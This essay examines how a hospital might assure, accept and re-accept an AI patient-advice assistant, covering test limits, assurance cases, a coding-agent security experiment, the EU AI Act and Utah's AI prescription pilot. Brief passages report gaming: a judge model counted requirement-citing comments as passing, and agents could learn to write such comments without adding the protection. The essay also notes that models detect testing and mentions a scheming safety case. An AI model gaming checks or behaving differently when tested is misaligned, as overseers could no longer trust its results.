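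The safety requirements could fail to cover dangerous drug combinations. For example, a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back, and the assistant recommends the usual dose. The two medicines together can cause serious bleeding, but neither program reacts, because the message contains no warning sign and the dose is below the maximum. If such replies are rare enough, the assistant still meets its failure-rate target.

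Passing the checks leaves several questions open:

- **Is the list of hazards complete?** Leveson describes a fertiliser plant that an experienced team analysed with HAZOP, an older method, before it opened. The team proposed 436 actions, but missed the need to cut off a gas valve in a certain kind of shutdown, which later contributed to a hydrogen fire.
- **Are the assumptions true, and will they stay true?** Phone calls to a sample of patients are unlikely to reveal a controlling husband.
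- **Do the derived requirements entail the original ones?** They clearly don't entail that no patient comes to harm, because the targets permit some dangerous replies.

More tests of the same kind won't answer these questions. Someone has to argue that the analysts looked in the right places, that the assumptions hold, and that the remaining failures are rare or mild enough. The argument can't be a proof because, as Jackson notes, a general statement about the environment may have any number of exceptions. But once it is written down in an assurance case, a nurse who knows about blood thinners can point out what is missing.

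Lee and colleagues observe that developers tend to infer that an AI system is safe because it is no worse than what it replaces, which may be a human service that nobody ever certified. The hospital could argue that the assistant misses no more emergencies than the nurses' telephone line. That would be a good reason to use the assistant if it and the nurses had assessed the same cases.

### Recording how far to believe a result

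The hospital also needs a way to record evidence of very different quality. Shaw proposes replacing the fixed, complete specification with what she calls a credential, a set of entries that each have four parts:

⟨attribute, value, credibility, provenance⟩

The attribute is a property of interest, such as response time. Credibility is the degree of confidence in the value, and provenance is where the value came from. A credential can contain several entries for one attribute, so a requirement, a measurement and an expert's opinion can stand side by side. After six weeks of use, the hospital's credential for missed emergencies might look like this:

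| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | At most 1 in 1,000 | 95% confidence | Requirement |
| Emergencies missed | None in 3,000 | Medium | Tests on transcripts of calls to the nurses' line |
| Emergencies missed | 3 in 420 | Medium | Reports from six weeks of use |
| Emergencies missed | More among patients who play down their pain | Low | Judgement of two nurses |

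If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more misses in 420 emergencies would be below 1%, so the results from use contradict the test, even though it would still be ticked off on a checklist. The reason may be where the test data came from, since callers answer a nurse's questions, whereas people who type may leave out the symptom that matters. The reports may also undercount the misses, because the hospital learns of one only if the patient comes in later.

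Credentials are more useful for recording disagreement than for resolving it. "Medium" has no fixed meaning, and Shaw does not say how engineers should combine the entries into a decision. She wants engineers to have a "field guide" that lists the cost, coverage and rigour of each assurance technique, but leaves the profession to produce it.

### Giving the requirements to a coding agent

Requirements also have to reach whoever writes the software, which is increasingly an AI agent. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, October 2026) reports an experiment on whether agents write more secure code when given explicit security requirements. Benchmarks usually give an agent a task, then run security tests it has not seen. A low score may mean that the agent can't write secure code, or that nobody told it which protections the task needed.

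Farinha used a program to pick the requirements in a security manual that matched each task. The requirements contained no ready-made code and no information about the tests. On the first benchmark, DualGauge, Claude Code wrote solutions to 59 Python tasks with and without the requirements, and another language model judged the test results. On the second, BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications with the requirements and 28 without, and the benchmark ran real exploits against them.

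| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench: working applications that withstood every exploit | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| BaxBench: worked and withstood every exploit, out of all | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

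The rise in DualGauge's security results is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the rise in solutions that passed both kinds of test, which Farinha had chosen beforehand as the main measure. On BaxBench, the rise from 65% to 86% comes mostly from a fall in the number of working applications. The requirements produced only one more application that was both working and secure. In two further runs, in which an agent wrote the BaxBench applications, the number that were both working and secure fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16.

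The tests themselves caused some of the functional failures. BaxBench tries to register a user with the password "pass1", which one application rejected because it required at least eight characters. Of the six BaxBench applications that worked only without the requirements, four failed with them because they were stricter than the tests allowed, and the other two had real errors.

A list of explicit requirements can also be incomplete. In one task the agent received 41 requirements, but none covered search patterns that take a program extremely long to process, and an attack with such a pattern succeeded. However, 16 of the 28 applications written with requirements limited how many requests or resources a user could take up, a protection that no test rewarded and that none of the applications written without requirements had.

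The experiment is small, with one attempt per task and one model in each run, and Farinha wrote the manual whose effect it measures. Still, it is a reason for the hospital to give its table to the vendor's coding agents before they start work. It also suggests a useful way to sort later failures, by whether the agent ignored a requirement, the list lacked one, or the test rejected correct code.

### When the measure replaces the quality

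Most of the checks in the hospital's table measure a substitute for the quality the hospital wants, and people can satisfy the substitute without providing the quality. In Farinha's experiment, the model that judged DualGauge marked two programs as passing every security test, although they had not run properly. Twice it marked a test as passed because a comment in the code cited a requirement's number. Nearly all the BaxBench applications written with requirements contained such comments. If buyers started counting these comments, agents could learn to write them without adding the protection the requirement calls for.

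Published methods for assessing AI carry the same risk. In *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues criticise existing schemes for typically checking functional properties and overlooking others, such as privacy and robustness. They propose a catalogue of 21 controls for five non-functional properties and illustrate it with a system that outlines tumours in MRI scans. One control for reliability passes if the data come from at least three makes of scanner and include certain types of image. Another passes if the developers have compared the model with a reference model, but the stated condition includes nothing about which one did better. These checks are sensible, but a system could pass all of them and still be unreliable.

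Good advice about writing requirements also pushes developers to use substitutes. CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, guidance on responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, recommends that every requirement have specific acceptance criteria. If nobody can determine whether the system meets a requirement, developers should revise or remove it. CSIRO admits that this is hard for things like human-centred values. Applying the rule strictly would remove both prohibited outcomes from the hospital's table and leave only their substitutes. It is better to keep the outcomes and mark them as claims that need an argument.

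Without them, the vendor could improve the numbers and make patients less safe. An assistant that treats every mention of pain as an emergency will miss very few real emergencies. But if it raises the alarm in 30% of the 990 other conversations each day, nurses will get about 300 false alarms for 10 real ones. They will start to answer more slowly and will no longer meet the condition that they respond within five minutes.

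The hospital can add a 5% limit on false alarms and use a sample of 1,000 ordinary messages to measure the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. That prevents this distortion, but a vendor may find others, so the hospital should also check the substitutes against what happens to patients. For example, doctors could review the cases of everyone admitted within two days of using the assistant to see whether a reply delayed their care.

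## Deciding whether to accept an AI system

Once the hospital has its test results and its assurance case, someone has to decide whether patients may use the assistant. For booking appointments, the test results are almost enough to decide this, because the assistant either books the slot the patient picked or it doesn't, and staff can correct an occasional mistake by phone. For safety and security, some risk remains after every check, and someone has to accept it knowingly. Tests can help estimate that risk, but they can't determine how much of it is acceptable.

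The hospital could accept a dangerous assistant, or reject a good one and leave patients waiting on the nurses' telephone line. More evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but patients keep waiting while nurses judge another 30,000 replies. The hospital therefore also has to decide when it has enough evidence.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the assistant misses one of the 3,000 emergency messages in the hospital's test, and the requirement allows at most one miss in 1,000. The observed miss rate is a third of the allowed rate, but an assistant that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 20% chance of doing at least this well. The test therefore doesn't show with 95% confidence whether the assistant meets or violates the requirement.

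If the vendor has to show that the assistant is safe enough, the hospital rejects it or runs a larger test, which needs about 4,750 messages to allow one miss. If a worried nurse has to show that the assistant is too dangerous, the hospital accepts it on the same evidence.

It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the vendor, who knows how the assistant works and profits from selling it, because patients can't examine it. But Herley argues that no observation can establish that a system is secure, so no vendor could prove security without qualification. The hospital should state beforehand what evidence will be enough, against which attackers and for how long. Otherwise its managers can quietly lower the standard for a cheap product.

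The people who decide whether to accept an AI system are rarely the people it could hurt. The vendor first decides to sell the assistant, a regulator may have to permit it, and the hospital's managers then choose whether to use it. If they are all wrong, a patient is harmed. A contract can shift part of the financial loss to the vendor, which gives the vendor a reason to look for dangers that the hospital can't see. But compensation doesn't make a leaked diagnosis secret again, and a small vendor may go bankrupt after one large claim.

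### What to ask for besides test results

| What the hospital asks for | What it adds | How it can disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| An assurance case | Reasons to expect that good results extend to cases nobody tested | The vendor may write it to justify a decision already made |
| Development records | Evidence that the test results mean what they seem to mean | The records may describe work that nobody did |
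| Access for outside reviewers | Objections from people who gain nothing from the sale | Reviewers can't assess parts they don't see |
| Incident reports | Failures in real use, including kinds that nobody tested for | People can't report harm they don't notice |
| Limits of use | A narrower claim, which needs less evidence | Staff may ignore the limits |
| An expiry date | A fixed day on which someone has to justify the risk again | Renewal may become a formality |
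| A right to withdraw the system | A way to limit the harm from a wrong decision | The hospital may no longer be able to manage without the system |

Development records can reveal problems that invalidate good test results. Schweighofer and colleagues list common problems from their audits of AI systems, including data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training. Repeating the test would give the same good result, but a record of where the training data came from could expose the leak.

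The right to withdraw the system is useful only if the hospital can act on it. If the hospital has dismissed the nurses who used to answer the telephone, switching off a faulty assistant would leave patients with nobody to ask. The hospital should therefore keep enough of the old service running to take over, and include that cost when it compares the assistant with the alternatives.

### Fixed rules and goals

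A regulator can write fixed rules, such as "block every dose above the maximum in this table". It can instead set a goal, such as "keep the risk from dangerous advice acceptably low", and require the vendor to argue that the system meets it.

Fixed rules are easy to check and apply equally to all vendors. A small company can work out in advance what it has to do, and an inspector doesn't need to be an expert in machine learning. Good rules also preserve lessons from past accidents that a new designer may never have heard of.

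But fixed rules can become obsolete. Adler and Klaes found in 2022 that the European safety standards for machinery did not account for machine learning, so a manufacturer could hardly show compliance for a machine that used learned behaviour for a safety function. The standards could keep such a machine off the market even if the AI made it safer. They add that an auditor can check every document a standard requires without finding any argument that those documents together establish safety. That argument is implicit in the standard, and it fails if its assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple, no longer hold.

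Setting goals rather than detailed rules leaves room for new designs and opens the developer's argument to scrutiny, but someone has to be able to judge that argument. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was full of errors, and the people who read it did not ground the aircraft. A regulator with too few experts to assess such arguments may do more good by setting rules it can enforce.

Standards for self-driving vehicles tend to set goals. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but sets no maximum accident rate. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives guidance on AI in road vehicles and also relies on a safety argument. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

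The hospital can use both approaches. It can impose fixed rules on the gateway because it knows enough about passwords and access to records. Nobody knows enough about medical advice from language models to list measures that would make it safe, so the vendor has to argue for the ones it chose.

### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act combines testing with other duties. The law sets goals for "high-risk" AI systems, and standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 43 covers conformity assessment (checking a system against the Act's requirements), and Article 72 covers monitoring after release. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed.

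| Article | What the provider has to test or measure | What depends on process and judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Performance against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand | Finding risks, reducing them and judging whether the rest is acceptable |
| 15 | Accuracy, which it declares in the instructions for use | What level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is "appropriate" |
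| 43 | Nothing further | Who carries out the assessment, and when a change requires a new one |
| 72 | Performance in real use, throughout the system's lifetime | A plan for collecting the data and acting on them |

Article 9 of the Act requires thresholds but leaves others to set them. It also requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying a standard for that judgement. Article 15 has the same problem, and two honest providers could easily disagree about what is "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in that article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

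*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It supported amendments that would have made reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits part of judging whether a risk is acceptable, and would have given regulators and affected groups a larger role. The final Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, but it requires the provider to reduce them "in as far as technically feasible". Taken literally, that wording leaves no room to consider cost.

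Providers have to compare costs and benefits at some point, because they can nearly always pay for one more safeguard. But the people who benefit from a system may not be the people it harms. An assistant might save 100,000 patients an hour's wait each and give one patient fatal advice. An analyst can put a price on both, but that patient's family could reasonably object to the trade. This is a strong reason to consult the people affected before setting the threshold.

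For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems without an outside body. A provider can therefore write the argument, judge it and profit from the result. Biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and products already covered by other EU safety laws go through the assessment those laws require.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would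 apply to an assistant that gives medical advice if it counts as a medical device, which it could.

A system that conforms to the standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, which covers quality management, or how a company organises its work.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement only delayed the problem. Raposo may be right about the burden, but the delay also leaves buyers with more to do. Until the end of 2027 at the earliest, the hospital can't rely on the Act to make its vendor manage risks or monitor the assistant, so it has to put those duties in the contract.

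The EU AI Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when its requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a public authority that buys one before the requirements apply should find out who will pay to make it compliant. For private buyers, the drawback of the exemption is that a vendor can stay outside the Act by not improving an old design.

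The regulation gives the EU's AI Office powers over some systems, mainly those built by the same company that developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system and have it withdrawn from the market. These powers could lead companies to assess their own systems more honestly, but the office will mostly use them after someone has found a reason for suspicion.

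### Risk reports on frontier models

The companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their risk management plans in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies accepted the burden of proof by treating the danger as real until shown otherwise, but they also judged whether their own safeguards were good enough.

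Publishing the argument lets outsiders challenge it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this the closest work to its own review, which involved only limited contact with the developer. Closer contact lets reviewers examine more evidence, but reviewers who need the company's permission to see the next model may hesitate to criticise the current one. A contract or law that guarantees access would reduce that pressure.

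The DeepMind reviewers also recommend that a developer fill the gaps they found in DeepMind's case and explain what observed behaviour would make its own case invalid. They say reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare their list with the developer's. The evidence should be stronger where harm would be more severe or harder to control, or where more people would be exposed to it. The hospital could ask its vendor for all of this.

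Governments may have reason to make such assessments compulsory, because a company that expects to earn a great deal from a release is badly placed to judge its own argument and can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor moves first. But Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, although waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected. They report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

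The warning applies most strongly to laws that prescribe particular tests. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test that is informative now may become much less so within a year, while the law still requires it. A duty to publish the argument and admit outside reviewers would stay useful for longer, because reviewers can point out that a test no longer works.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

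Regulators can also accept a system in stages. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that it had permission for a pilot of AI prescriptions in Utah, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Its AI writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by physicians. If they find no errors, the 3/n rule gives the following limits at 95% confidence:

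| Stage | What physicians do | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | What happens to a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription beforehand | 3% | A physician can stop it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review every decision afterwards | 0.6%, counting all 500 patients | It reaches the patient, and a physician may correct it later |
| After that | Check a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample | It reaches the patient, and perhaps nobody notices |

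The first stage is a weak test. If the AI makes a mistake with 1% of patients, it still has a 37% chance of making none with the first 100. It would then make mistakes with about four of the next 400, and each mistake would reach the patient before a physician saw it. The second stage would very probably reveal an error rate of 1%, but it would reveal little about rare dangers. If one patient in 10,000 gets a prescription that causes serious harm, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 does.

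The usual conditions for the 3/n rule apply here too. For example, if physicians see only the photographs and answers that the AI saw, they may miss whatever the patient left out.

Weekly samples are mainly useful for noticing that something has gone badly wrong. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5%. A sample of 20 prescriptions has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

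An error rate of 0.6% would be alarming for blood thinners but may be tolerable for acne creams, because a poor choice from a short list of creams seldom does lasting harm. The limit on what the AI may prescribe therefore probably protects patients more than the first 500 reviews do.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out the legal terms of the experiment. The permission lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal, which includes a safety protocol. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement by Utah. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation from the company under any law that the agreement doesn't waive, so much of the financial risk stays with the company.

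The hospital could copy this arrangement, but it would have to count emergencies rather than all conversations. If nurses approve every reply for three days, they will check about 3,000 conversations, of which only 30 concern emergencies. Even if the assistant handles all 30 correctly, it may miss up to 10% of emergencies. Checking 3,000 real emergencies would take about 17 hours of nurses' time a day for 300 days. The hospital may decide to pay for this, or it may start by using the assistant for bookings and leave medical questions to the nurses.

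### When acceptance lapses

An acceptance decision applies to one version of a system in one setting. The CrowdStrike accident of July 2024, in which a faulty file crashed millions of computers, shows how easily people can overlook a change. In Shaw's paraphrase of the company's first analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February, the code had been fine for months, and the company had released only data the night before the crashes. The company released a fix within hours, but people had to restart many of the computers by hand, and Shaw cites an estimate of more than 5 billion dollars in damage.

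Those months without trouble were evidence that the code worked with earlier files, but they couldn't show how it would handle a faulty one. Shaw observes that data are as important as code but that developers validate data less often.

The hospital's nightly check has the same weakness, because it compares only the model's files with those of the tested version. If a pharmacist types 400 instead of 40 into the table of maximum doses, the filter starts to let dangerous doses through, but the check misses the error because the model's files haven't changed. The nightly check should cover the table too, and a second pharmacist should approve every edit to it.

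| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | What the hospital should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model | Every test of the model's replies | The failure-rate tests and the simulated attacks |
| A pharmacist edits the dose table | Tests of the dose filter | The filter's tests for the medicines concerned, and a check that the program still runs |
| The hospital opens the assistant to children | Samples of messages from adults | The hazard analysis, and tests with messages about children |
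| Fewer nurses work at night | The record of answering alerts within five minutes | The unannounced test alerts, at night |
| Attackers discover a new technique | Penetration tests that didn't use it | A penetration test that does |

Repeating every test after every change would also be dangerous. When PHP's developers released their emergency fixes in October 2026, a hospital that required 500 hours of nurses' judgements before installing them would have left its servers open to attack. An assurance case helps because it records which claims depend on which parts of the system. A repair to the web server doesn't change what the model writes, so the hospital can install it after a few hours of technical tests.

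Article 43 of the AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. This exemption is sensible if that assessment covered the worst change the plan allows. But CrowdStrike's file was a routine kind of update and still did enormous damage, so planning a change does not show that it is harmless.

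Gradual changes are the hardest to notice. Shaw warns that successful products tend to accumulate new responsibilities, and says people should demand more confidence as automation increases and failures become more serious. The assistant might begin by booking appointments, then answer questions about opening hours, then about side effects, until nurses start forwarding it the messages they have no time to read. Each step is so small that nobody asks for a new decision. An expiry date forces the hospital to compare what the assistant does now with what the managers originally accepted.
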